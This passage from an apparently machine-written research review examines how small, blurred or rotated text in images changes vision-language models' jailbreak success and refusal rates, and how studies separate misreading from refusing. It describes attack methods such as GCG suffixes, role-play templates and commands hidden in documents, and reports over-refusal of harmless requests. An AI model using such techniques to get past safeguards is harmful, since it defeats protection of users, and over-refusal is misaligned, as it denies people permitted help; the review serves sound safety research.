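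The three benchmarks also tested models of different ages. The models in CAPTURE include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, while the newest in COGNITION is GPT-5.1, from November 2025. None of the benchmarks shows what the latest models can read.

*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on letters drawn with typed symbols (ASCII art). Five models received the drawings as images, and none copied more than 0.2% of the strings exactly. Exact copying was a hard test because the strings had 7 to 15 random characters. But strict marking doesn't fully explain the low scores, since even the best model's output was on average only 55% similar to the correct string.

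Chong did not measure how well people read these drawings, so the size of the gap between people and models is unknown. Models also failed when they received the symbols as typed text, so poor vision does not fully explain their failures.

### When a refusal counts as an error

A model or its provider may refuse to solve a CAPTCHA, but none of the three benchmarks reports refusals separately from wrong answers. A score of 57%, about the average for letters and digits in CAPTURE, could come from a model that never refuses and solves 57% of the puzzles, or from one that refuses 40% and solves 95% of the rest.

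The problem is clearest in CAPTURE, where the prompt openly asks the model to solve a CAPTCHA. Zhang and Zhou compare each reply with the correct answer, so a refusal counts as an error. GPT-4o scored 95% on words, so it rarely refused those puzzles, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71%, and some of its errors could be refusals. The scores are therefore best treated as minimum estimates of reading ability.

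Wu and colleagues also record only whether an answer passes. Because their fine-tuning rewards correct answers, it could reduce refusals as well as improve reading, so the gain may overstate how much the model's reading improved.

For some models in COGNITION, Wang and colleagues discarded replies that included text outside the required format, which would include any refusal with an explanation. Such refusals lower the score if discarded replies count as failures, but if discarded replies are left out of the total, the score covers only puzzles that the model attempted.

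### Two texts in one image

DecoyBench, published in September 2026, avoids this difficulty because models have to read harmless phrases, with no mention of CAPTCHAs. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images, each with two English texts in the same place, one formed by thin, sharp outlines and the other by soft shading. The two texts have the same number of words and letters, averaging about 17 characters each. In their example, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

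Ten people, two for each fifth of the collection, read the images at 512 × 512 and 64 × 64 pixels. They had no time limit and could view the screen from any distance. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received the same images. The plain prompt was a request for all the text, while the guided prompt contained a description of both layers and instructions to read the outlines first and then the shading. A reading counted as correct only if the whole text matched, apart from capitalization and extra spaces.

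| Text and image size | People | Models, plain prompt | Models, guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlined, 512 pixels | 99.7% | 80.3–98.7% | 94.0–99.7% |
| Shaded, 512 pixels | 96.3% | 0% | 0–1.0% |
| Outlined, 64 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded, 64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7–100% | 95.0–100% |

At 512 pixels, people read both texts in 96.0% of images. The best model read the shaded text in only 1% of them (three of 300), even with the guided prompt. At 64 pixels, every model read at least 93.7% of the shaded texts. The models could therefore read these words and did not refuse to copy them. At 512 pixels, the outlines stopped them from reading the shaded text.

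Each pixel in the small version of the image covers an area of 8 × 8 pixels in the large one, so shrinking the image blends the thin outlines into their surroundings but keeps the shape of broad shading. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that models rely more on sharp edges than on broad shading when an image contains both.

The models also failed in different ways. With the guided prompt at 512 pixels, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Luna usually returned a second text despite instructions not to guess, and it was almost always wrong. A few of these texts had some correct letters, but most were unrelated to the shaded text. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always returned only one text. A wrong second text and a missing one both score zero for the shaded layer.

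The human scores may be somewhat too high because each reader apparently saw the same images at both sizes, and anyone who saw the small version first would already have known the shaded text. The study also had only ten readers and used a single lettering style. İncidelen and colleagues did not test the layers separately. They also did not try sizes between 64 and 512 pixels, so the size at which the shaded text becomes readable is unknown. These limits do not undermine the contrast between the models' own results at the two sizes.

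### Legibility to people and to models

Either people or machines may be better at reading a given image of text. People could read DecoyBench's shaded text at 512 pixels, but models could not. In MCA-Bench, three general models solved 92–96% of distorted words within two attempts, compared with 88.5% for people, and the 2005 network read rippled characters that people could not. A researcher therefore cannot judge by eye whether a model can read a test image, and an image that looks illegible may still convey a request to a model.

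Lowering an image's resolution usually removes detail that a model needs to read the text, but in DecoyBench it removed detail that interfered with reading. A guard model and the main model may therefore read different text from the same file if they view it at different sizes.

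## How studies tell a failure to read from a failure to refuse

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the model refused the requests or that it could not read them. To tell the two apart, researchers have to sort the harmless replies by cause, and some replies fit more than one cause.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Typical reply | Harmful help? | Did a safeguard work? |
|---|---|---|---|
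| Not read | The text is too blurred to make out | No | Not tested |
| Read and refused | A refusal that mentions the harm | No | Yes |
| Read and complied with | The help requested | Yes | No |
| Other | An answer to a misread question, an off-topic description or nothing at all | No | Unclear |

A reply can fit two categories. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals by whether the model should not do something or cannot do it. They gave up on making their 16 categories mutually exclusive because one reply can have both reasons. For example, a text-only model asked for a gruesome picture can decline because the picture is gruesome and because it cannot draw. A model might similarly reply that a blurred request is hard to read and also seems harmful.

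A judge that must choose one label needs a rule for such replies, and the rule affects the results. Ren and colleagues told their judge model to choose failure to engage with the request over any kind of refusal when both applied. This category includes misreadings, repetition of the prompt and irrelevant answers, so it combines requests the model did not read with most of the "other" row.

The ASR also depends on how a study counts partial refusals, which fulfil part of the request and withhold the rest. Ren and colleagues labelled 48% of LLaVA-1.5's replies to images of written requests as full compliance and 30% as partial refusals. Counting the partial refusals as harmful help would raise the ASR from 48% to 78%.

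### Two rates inside the attack success rate

Let R mean that the model read enough of the request to know what it asked for, and C that it complied by giving harmful help. Then

ASR = P(R) × P(C|R) + P(not R) × P(C|not R)

P(R) is the share of requests the model read, and P(C|R) is the share of those requests it complied with. The last term covers harmful help with requests the model did not read. It is usually small, because a model can rarely give such help without reading the request.

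The size of the last term depends on how a study defines reading. LLaVA-1.5 could not transcribe the text in Ren and colleagues' images, yet it complied with 48% of the requests. Most of that 48% belongs in the last term if reading means accurate transcription, but it belongs in the first term if reading means getting the gist. A model can therefore fail a transcription test and still understand enough of a harmful request to answer it.

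The table uses invented figures and sets the last term to zero.

| Text and model behaviour | Requests read | Share of those complied with | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear text | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Blurred text, model reads less | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Blurred text, model complies less | 90% | 13.3% | 12% |
| Blurred text, model reads less but complies more | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Blur cuts the ASR from 36% to 12% in two of these cases, but the model is more cautious in only one of them. In the bottom row, the ASR stays at 36% even though the model complies much more often with what it reads, so an unchanged ASR doesn't show that the safeguard is intact.

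### Fifty requests in 6-pixel type

In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested four models on harmful requests in degraded images, then altered the images to make them easier for models to parse and tested again. They also sorted the failures by type. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 50 requests in 6-pixel text. The last row was calculated by subtraction.

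| Outcome | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 35 | 10 |
| Refused | 10 | 28 |
| Complied with | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 5 | 11 |

The attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 0% to 2%, although GPT-4o read far more of the altered images than of the originals. If it read every request it refused or complied with, it read at least 10 of the original images and 29 of the altered ones. If it also read the requests in the "other" row, it read 15 and 40. The share of requests it read therefore rose from 20–30% to 58–80%, and its refusals prevented almost all of the harmful help that could have followed.

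Balakrishnan and Mendapara's choice of requests limits what these counts can show. They chose requests that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had complied with when typed, but that had failed on both models as degraded images. The starting ASR is 0% because of this selection. A few requests could succeed on a second run even with unaltered images, so the single success in the table may be chance.

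The selection also makes the 28 refusals surprising, because GPT-4o had complied with all 50 requests in typed form. Some of the requests may have been borderline ones that it would refuse on another attempt. Putting the requests in images may also have made GPT-4o more likely to refuse, and so may the alteration itself. Results from Mistral Large 3 give some support to the last possibility. On text with blur, noise and low contrast combined, its refusals rose from one to seven after the alteration, and its ASR fell from 86% to 74%.

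On text rotated by 90 degrees, Claude's refusals instead fell from 27 to 19, its empty replies fell from 13 to 8, and its attack success rate rose from 0% to 22%. Better reading alone would not explain fewer refusals, so the alteration probably also made Claude more likely to comply with some requests.

Claude's empty replies are hard to classify. On heavily blurred text, it returned nothing for 39 of 50 requests before the alteration and for 14 afterwards, while its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 28%. Balakrishnan and Mendapara treat the empty replies as a failure to process the image, but they could also come from refusals that produced no text or from a technical fault. If the 39 replies were refusals, the higher ASR would suggest that the alteration weakened refusal rather than improved reading. Empty replies were three times as common on blurred text as on rotated text, which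 fits a reading failure. Asking Claude to copy out the text in the same blurred images would be a more direct test.

### What a separate transcription can establish

In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) prompted models to respond to images of harmful requests and, separately, to transcribe the same images. They then compared average transcription accuracy with the attack success rate at each resolution.

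Averages from two separate calls only set limits on how often a model both read a request and complied with it. Suppose a model transcribes 80% of requests correctly and gives harmful help on 40%. The 20% it could not transcribe might account for half of the harmful help or for none of it. The model therefore both read and complied with between 20% and 40% of requests, and P(C|R) is between 25% and 50%. Likewise, if the model refuses 50% of requests, it both read and refused between 30% and 50% of them.

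Measuring accuracy per character makes these limits even looser. Song and colleagues measured 92% character accuracy and 89% word accuracy in the condition where Claude Sonnet 4.5's ASR peaked. These figures don't give the share of requests that Claude read, because the errors could be spread over many requests or concentrated in a few.

Researchers can narrow the range by matching each transcription with the reply to the same image and calculating the attack success rate (ASR) only for requests the model transcribed correctly. Some uncertainty remains because a model may read text more accurately when it is asked to transcribe it.

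Asking a model to transcribe the text and answer in a single reply would link the two directly, but it could change the behaviour under study. Song and colleagues tried such a prompt as a defence, and it greatly reduced the attack success rate. The prompt also told the model to check the text for harm, so the transcription may not have caused the drop.

### When every refusal counts as understanding

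In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) instead inferred from a model's reply whether it had understood the request. They built a program that moves the key phrases of a typed request into an image as a numbered list and leaves placeholders in the typed text. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5 on four sets of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones.

Their understanding score is 1 if the reply is a refusal or is relevant to the request, and 0 otherwise. A reply counts as unsafe if it is relevant and not a refusal. To detect refusals, the program searches for phrases such as "I'm unable" and words such as "illegal" and "unethical".

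A reply of "I'm unable to read this" therefore counts as both a safe refusal and proof that the model understood the request. If a model gives that reply to 40 of 100 harmful requests, refuses 30 because they are harmful, complies with 20 and goes off topic on 10, the 40 replies count as safe refusals along with the 30.

| Measure | By the *Text2VLM* rules | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood | 90 | 50 |
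| Refusals because of harm | 70 | 30 |
| Share of understood requests complied with | 22% | 40% |

The keyword rule can also miss harmful answers. If a model answers a request in full but adds that the activity is illegal, the program records a refusal.

Human reviewers found that 93% of the program's refusal labels were correct, but that average doesn't show how many of the errors involved unreadable text. Errors would probably be more common with blurred or very small text, because more replies would be about legibility.

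Downer and colleagues found that models understood the harmless requests almost perfectly when typed, and noticeably less well when the key phrases were in an image. Any reply of "I'm unable to read this" would have raised the comprehension score for images, so the true drop in comprehension may be larger. Every model refused fewer harmful requests with images, and the drop was clearest for medical requests. Refusals also fell among requests that the program counted as understood. The scoring problem can't explain this fall, because counting reading failures as refusals would have added refusals to the image results and made the fall look smaller.

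Two other features of the program weaken the comparison between typed and image requests. It shortened requests longer than 200 characters before making the images, so some were worded differently from the typed originals. In 25% of the cases that people checked, it also left at least one harmful phrase in the typed text, where the model could respond to it without reading the image.

In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested understanding separately from refusal in assistants for smart glasses. They gave ten models harmful spoken requests with video from the user's viewpoint, and asked in separate questions what the user wanted to do, who could be harmed and how. Models often recognised a harm and assisted with it anyway. Han and colleagues also warn that a model may refuse without understanding the risk.

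### Safety by failure

The term "safety by failure" comes from *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026). The researchers translated the requests from *MM-SafetyBench* into 11 languages and tested three VLMs. Two of them, the open models PALO and PARROT, acquired most of their multilingual image skills late in training, from instruction data. The third, Qwen3-VL, had multilingual data at several stages of its training.

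When the text in the image was in English, PALO gave unsafe replies to up to 35% of requests and PARROT to up to 39%. When it was in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu, PALO's rate fell to between 0% and 4%. Refusals don't explain the drop, because PALO's refusal rate was also close to zero. Many of its replies described scenes that were not in the image or made no sense, and Malik and colleagues conclude that PALO could not read the scripts.

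The same thing happened with typed requests. PALO's unsafe rate was 24–33% in languages it handled well, such as English and Spanish, but only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, again with few refusals. Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate, by contrast, was lowest in English (3%) and highest in Bengali (16%). PALO had seemed safe in Bengali only because its comprehension of the language was so poor.

Malik and colleagues' figures only partly support their description of Qwen3-VL's safety across languages as genuine. For text in images, the model's unsafe rate was 5–16% and its refusal rate 4–21%, so at least 63% of replies were neither unsafe nor refusals. Some of these may have been sensible answers to mild requests about law or money, but others may have been misreadings. Having the model transcribe the same images would show how many were misreadings.

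A model that cannot read may also refuse everything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, studied typed text in unusual characters rather than images. Mistral-7B could not decode any of the text written in a bold mathematical alphabet, and it refused every request, harmful or harmless. PALO, by contrast, almost never refused text it could not read, so the refusal rate alone cannot show whether a model has read a request.

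### The controls a sound study needs

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same request, typed with no image | The model treats the request this way in any form |
| A transcription of the same image | The model could not read the text |
| Harmless text in the same rendering | The model refuses anything that looks like this |
| The same typed prompt with an image that has no text | The presence of an image changed the result |
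| Repeated runs | The result is chance variation |

The typed version must have the same wording as the image, or a change in wording could explain any difference in the model's responses. Transcription scoring also needs to allow for small errors. Zhang and colleagues found that requiring an exact match counted nearly perfect copies as failures, which made their models look worse at reading than they were.

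Zhang and colleagues found that tests of disguised text lacked harmless text as a control. They gave four small models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, first in plain text and then in a test format that used lookalike characters. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In the test format, it refused 99% of both, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama as slightly safer than Qwen, although Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

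Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the over-refusal by keeping the test's standard instructions but leaving the characters unaltered. Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests, so the instructions accounted for most of its over-refusal. For Qwen, the altered characters were the cause, and the instructions made almost no difference. Image studies have the same problem because they usually pair the picture with a typed prompt. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), models refused 10–60% of images of harmful text when the typed question was harmless, and 61–100% when the typed prompt was a neutral template. Researchers should therefore keep the typed prompt the same across all image conditions.

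That study also paired the same typed questions with a harmful picture, a blank image or no image. The blank image is a necessary control because even a picture with no content can make a model refuse more or less often, according to *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Without it, a researcher could wrongly attribute that effect to the appearance of the text.

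Repeated runs matter because models do not always give the same reply. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three runs per prompt. Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the share of prompts whose outcome changed between runs from 19.4% to 7.8%. Testing only a few requests also leaves the true success rate uncertain. One success in 50, as in GPT-4o's results on 6-pixel type, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

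Researchers also need to check the judge itself, which they can do easily by running it on replies to plain harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a standard judge, it labeled 61–70% of the replies as successful attacks, although there was no attack to detect. They dropped the attack success rate from their study and reported only refusals. A second judge, used to detect refusals, made models look safer than they were because it counted a reply that merely repeated the disguised text as a refusal.

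## Experiments on font size, rotation, blur and contrast

In *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026), Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco kept the wording of harmful requests fixed and changed how the text looked. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) but not transcription accuracy, so their results show which renderings made the models comply less often, but not how often the models had read the request.

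The researchers took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used the subset in which the requests had already been rewritten with known jailbreak methods. About 40% of the prompts concern toxic or biased content and 25% malicious use. Each fit in a 1,024-pixel square at the largest font size, 28 pixels. The researchers rendered each prompt as an image in black sans-serif type on white at twelve font sizes, and alongside each image they typed an instruction to follow the instructions in it. For the text-only baseline, they typed the prompt itself.

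The experiments used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, all with the provider's guardrails off, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B. GPT-4o judged every reply, including its own, by lenient criteria.

### Font size

| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 px | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 px | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
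| 10 px | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 px | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 px | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

The ASR rose steeply between font sizes of 6 and 10 pixels and then levelled off. At 8 pixels, Mistral and Qwen reached about 90% of their ASR at 28 pixels, while GPT-4o and Claude reached about 60%. GPT-4o's lag may come partly from resizing, which reduces 8-pixel type to 6 pixels, but resizing cannot explain Claude's lag.

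Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models begin to read text reliably at around 8–10 pixels. That fits the shape of the curve, but they inferred it from the harmful answers and did not test reading separately. Even in 6-pixel type, Qwen gave harmful help with 24% of requests, about half its rate at 28 pixels. It may have read many of these requests well, or it may have recognized only the topic and given a general answer that a lenient judge counted as harmful.

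Font size also changes how much of the image is blank. A prompt that fills the square at 28 pixels covers about 5% of it at 6 pixels, because the area shrinks with the square of the font size. Blank space could affect the answer even if every letter stayed legible. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a composite attack image with different padding and borders. The ASR on one small model, Gemma-3-4B, differed by 19 points between the two versions. They ran the comparison only once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

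### Typed and rendered requests

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful help far less often when the prompts were in images than when they were typed, even if the type in the images was large and clear. Mistral's attack success rate (ASR) fell by about ten percentage points, and Qwen's hardly changed. In the early studies, images raised the ASR. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference, because SALAD-Bench's jailbreak methods had already made the typed versions effective. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also newer than the models in the early studies.

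Much of GPT-4o's drop comes from 229 of the 1,000 prompts, to which an automated method called GCG had added a string of near-random characters chosen to make a model comply. These prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 76.4% of the time when typed, but only 4.9% of the time in 20-pixel images. For Claude, the rate fell from 59.4% to 11.4%. The strings work through the exact tokens a model receives, which an image does not reproduce. VLMs are also worse at reading random characters than ordinary words. The model could therefore read the request correctly while the added string lost its effect.

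Without the GCG prompts, the typed and rendered rates are about 23% and 8% for GPT-4o and about 43% and 20% for Claude. Excluding these prompts cuts GPT-4o's gap by nearly half. Both models can probably read type of 20 pixels or more, so misreading is unlikely to explain most of the remaining difference. The models may refuse more readily when a request arrives in an image, or the typed instruction to follow the image may make refusal more likely. The text-only baseline had no such instruction, so the comparison does not separate these explanations.

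### Rotation, blur, noise and contrast

Balakrishnan and colleagues also altered the 20-pixel images in nine ways, though they count ten transformations because they include the unaltered baseline. Moderate blur had a standard deviation of two pixels, and heavy blur had a standard deviation of five. The low-contrast setting halved the contrast. Combined degradation applied blur, noise and low contrast.

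| Rendering at 20 px | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Grey background | 8.1% | 17.0% | 76.0% | 44.0% |
| Inverted colours | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Low contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
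| Rotation, 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotation, 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Combined degradation | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Both this test and the font-size test included unaltered images with 20-pixel type, so comparing their results gives a rough check on how much the results vary by chance. The ASR in the two tests was 7.7% and 6.0% for GPT-4o, 16.4% and 18.0% for Claude, 73.8% and 74.5% for Mistral, and 48.2% and 43.4% for Qwen. Qwen's gap is large for two runs on the same 1,000 prompts, so the images or settings may also have differed slightly. A change of one or two points in the table is therefore weak evidence of an effect, as is a change of even five points for Qwen.

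By that standard, grey backgrounds, inverted colours and noise had no clear effect on any model. Low contrast and moderate blur may have lowered Claude's ASR slightly. Moderate blur appears to have lowered Qwen's ASR by 5 points. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues reported a 10-point drop in Cisco's blog post about the study because they used the other baseline.

Rotation had a much larger effect. At 30°, Claude's ASR fell from 18.0% to 8.3%, a relative drop of 54%, compared with 49% for Mistral and 43% for Qwen. Claude lost fewer percentage points than Mistral only because it started much lower. The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude as less affected by rotation, which is true only of GPT-4o. The blog post more accurately reports that a 30° rotation roughly halved the ASR of Claude, Mistral and Qwen.

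Oddly, a 30° tilt reduced Claude's and Mistral's ASR slightly more than a 90° turn, possibly because of cropping. A square tilted by 30° no longer fits its original frame, so either the canvas must be enlarged or the corners are cut off, along with any words in them. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not say which they did. If the tilt cut off some words, part of the drop came from missing text.

Heavy blur lowered the ASR by 42% for Qwen and 96% for Claude, relative to the unaltered images. Combined degradation lowered it less than heavy blur did, but far more than its parts did separately. Moderate blur, noise and low contrast each changed Mistral's ASR by a point or less, but together they lowered it by 30 points. The paper does not specify whether the parts had the same strengths in both tests, but if they did, their effects compounded strongly. Cheng and colleagues found similar compounding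 when they combined pixelation with snow in a test of harmless questions.

### The distance between an image and its text

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a cheap way to predict which images would get harmful answers. They used multimodal embedding models, which turn a text or an image into a single vector and are trained to give matching texts and images similar vectors. For a prompt with text vector *t* and a rendering with image vector *i*, the distance is

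d = ‖ *i*/‖*i*‖ − *t*/‖*t*‖ ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the distance depends on the angle θ between the two, with d² = 2 − 2 cos θ. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and about 1.41 when they are at right angles.

With the JinaCLIP embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 for the smallest type to 1.090 for the largest, equivalent to a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.20 to about 0.41. With a second embedding model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the distance fell from 0.976 at 6 pixels to 0.739 at 26 pixels, then rose to 0.773 at 28 pixels.

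Across the twelve font sizes, shorter distances correlated with higher ASR for all four models (r = −0.71 to −0.93). Across the transformations, correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.99. All of these were statistically significant except the weakest, for GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL-Embedding (p = 0.052), although the paper describes the relationship as significant for every model.

### What the correlation rests on

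Each font-size correlation uses only twelve points, one average for each size. The two smallest sizes, 6 and 8 pixels, have by far the longest JinaCLIP distances and mostly the lowest ASR. Recalculating from the published averages without these two sizes shows how much the correlations depend on them.

| Embedding model and font sizes | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
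|---|---|---|---|---|
| JinaCLIP, all twelve sizes | −0.80 | −0.73 | −0.71 | −0.80 |
| JinaCLIP, 10–28 px | +0.21 | +0.80 | −0.13 | −0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all twelve sizes | −0.84 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 10–28 px | +0.08 | +0.46 | −0.45 | −0.59 |

With ten data points, a correlation needs an absolute value above about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Only Claude's correlation of +0.80 meets that threshold, and it has the wrong sign, largely because Claude's ASR peaked at 10 pixels. Distance predicts little about the effect of font size once the text is large enough to read, and the correlations mostly reflect the difference between very small type and all larger sizes.

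Changes in JinaCLIP's distance also don't match changes in Mistral's ASR. Between 6 and 8 pixels, the distance fell by only 0.023 while Mistral's ASR rose from 15.0% to 67.9%. Between 10 and 28 pixels, the distance fell by 0.102 while Mistral's ASR rose by one point. This is probably because JinaCLIP itself has trouble reading small letters. Jina AI's *Jina CLIP v2* (2024) gives the model's input size as 512 × 512 pixels, so shrinking a 1,024-pixel square to fit turns 10-pixel type into 5-pixel type. As the type gets larger and JinaCLIP reads more of the text, the distance can keep falling even at sizes where the larger models can already read all of it.

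Qwen3-VL-Embedding probably measures legibility more directly. It is built on Qwen3-VL, and its training data include questions about text in images (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*). It is therefore related to one of the four models under test, and its strongest font-size correlation is with that model. A large distance may simply mean that the embedding model could not read the image, and images that one model cannot read are often hard for others too.

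Legibility does not determine whether a model refuses, and the JinaCLIP distance between an image and its text predicts refusal poorly. Inverted colours and a 30° tilt gave almost the same distance (1.144 and 1.150), but the attack success rate against Mistral was 74.0% with inverted colours and 37.7% with the tilt. The type of jailbreak also mattered more than distance. Prompts from GPTFuzz, an automated method, had the shortest average distance (1.07), but none succeeded against GPT-4o when shown as images. Prompts from TAP, another method, had a longer average distance (1.12) and succeeded 38.4% of the time.

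In their follow-up, Balakrishnan and Mendapara altered degraded images to reduce their distance from their text, which also tests whether distance has a causal effect. If a smaller distance increased compliance, the ASR should have risen throughout. It rose for GPT-4o and Claude, which started at 0% and could not fall, but Mistral's ASR fell in three of the five settings and Qwen's in two. With 50 requests per setting, some of these changes may be due to chance.

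Cisco's blog post recommends distance as a way to flag risky images that takes little computation. Calculating it requires the original text. The researchers had that text, but a company receiving an unknown image would not. The company would have to extract the text with OCR, and could then check it directly. It could instead compare the image with a library of known attacks, but the study did not test this.

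### How much of the drop is lost reading

Small type, rotation and heavy blur can each make models less likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the wording stays the same. Chance is an unlikely explanation, given the 1,000 prompts and the size of the largest drops. But the model could have read fewer requests, complied with a smaller share of those it read, or both. Suppose Claude read every request in the unaltered images, where its ASR was 18.0%. If it kept complying with the same share of the requests it read, it must have read 46% of those tilted by 30° (8.3 ÷ 18.0) and 4% of the heavily blurred ones (0.7 ÷ 18.0). If it read them all, it must have complied with a much smaller share.

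Several results suggest that the ASR fell because the models could not read the text. The largest drops came mostly from changes that smear or shrink letters, while noise, low contrast and inverted colours, which leave the letter shapes intact, had little effect. If an unusual appearance alone made the models cautious, inverted colours should also have lowered the ASR. In the follow-up, GPT-4o replied that it could not read most of the 50 requests it received in 6-pixel type. These results do not show what share of the requests each model read.

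In a later study, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two by measuring ordinary performance in the same renderings. They hid harmless commands in documents and asked models questions about the documents. When they enlarged the type from 20 to 32 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B became over 25 percentage points more likely to obey a command to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. Widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels had a similar effect. The coarsest rendering also made the documents themselves harder to use, lowering the model's score on clean documents from 48.7 to 42.2.

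Liu and colleagues also found that models often didn't follow commands they could read. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied out 91% of the commands to add a line to its answer but carried out only 38% of them. For these commands and commands to reformat the answer, the researchers also tested Qwen with an OCR transcript in place of the page. Qwen followed 42% of the commands in the transcripts, even though the transcripts contained OCR errors, and 1% of those in the images, so misread characters alone could not explain the difference. Liu and colleagues told their models to distrust the documents, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues told theirs to follow the image. The results therefore show that a model can read a command without following it, but not how often this happened in the Cisco tests.

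In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) compared font sizes on pages without attacks before testing a defence that turns documents into images. They chose 16-point type because GPT-5.4 mini read 12-point type much less accurately. Balakrishnan and colleagues could have added a similar check by showing each model 50 harmless sentences in each of their 21 renderings. This would have required only 1,050 more replies per model, about 5% of the number they collected from images. The check matters because degradation does not always lower the ASR. Song and colleagues found that moderately low resolution raised it while the text was still largely legible.

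## Experiments on lowered resolution

Song and colleagues gave ten VLMs harmful requests rendered as images at nine resolutions and measured how well the models could copy the text from the same images. For most models, the attack success rate (ASR) peaked at resolutions that blurred the letters but left most of the text legible. This result appears to contradict the Cisco study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which very small type and heavy blur lowered the ASR.

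Developers can save tokens by rendering text as low-resolution images. In *Glyph*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned long documents into compact images so that a VLM could process them with a third to a quarter as many tokens. They estimate that *Jane Eyre* takes about 240,000 tokens as text and 80,000 as images. Lower resolutions and smaller fonts compress the text further but make it less clear. A system that saves tokens this way could therefore present text to a model at the sizes where Song and colleagues found weaker refusals.

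### How the test worked

Song and colleagues collected harmful requests from three public sets, removed near-duplicates and rewrote the rest with a published role-play jailbreak template. The final set had 770 prompts. They rendered each prompt in 9-point Helvetica, cropped the image to the text and saved it at nine resolutions from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI), for a total of 6,930 images. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so the size of the type in pixels is

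pixels = points × DPI ÷ 72

At 60 DPI, 9-point type is 7.5 pixels high (9 × 60 ÷ 72). At 300 DPI, it is 37.5 pixels high.

Each image came with a typed instruction to answer the questions in it and do nothing else. In a separate call, the models had to transcribe the image. For the text-only baseline, the researchers typed the same role-play prompts.

Three language models judged whether each reply was unsafe. They agreed on 95.9% of replies, and people decided the rest. People also checked 200 of the unanimous verdicts and agreed with all of them. The criteria were broad enough that even a supportive attitude towards a harmful request counted as unsafe. The judges apparently saw only the reply, so one that just repeated harmful text from the image might also have counted as unsafe.

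### Three ranges of resolution

The table shows the share of characters each model copied correctly and its ASR at each resolution. Qwen3-VL-235B is a large open model from Alibaba.

| Resolution | Type size | Claude Sonnet 4.5, characters | ASR | GPT-4.1, characters | ASR | Qwen3-VL-235B, characters | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DPI | 1.9 px | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
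| 30 DPI | 3.8 px | 53.6% | 0.3% | 69.3% | 31.8% | 58.1% | 35.2% |
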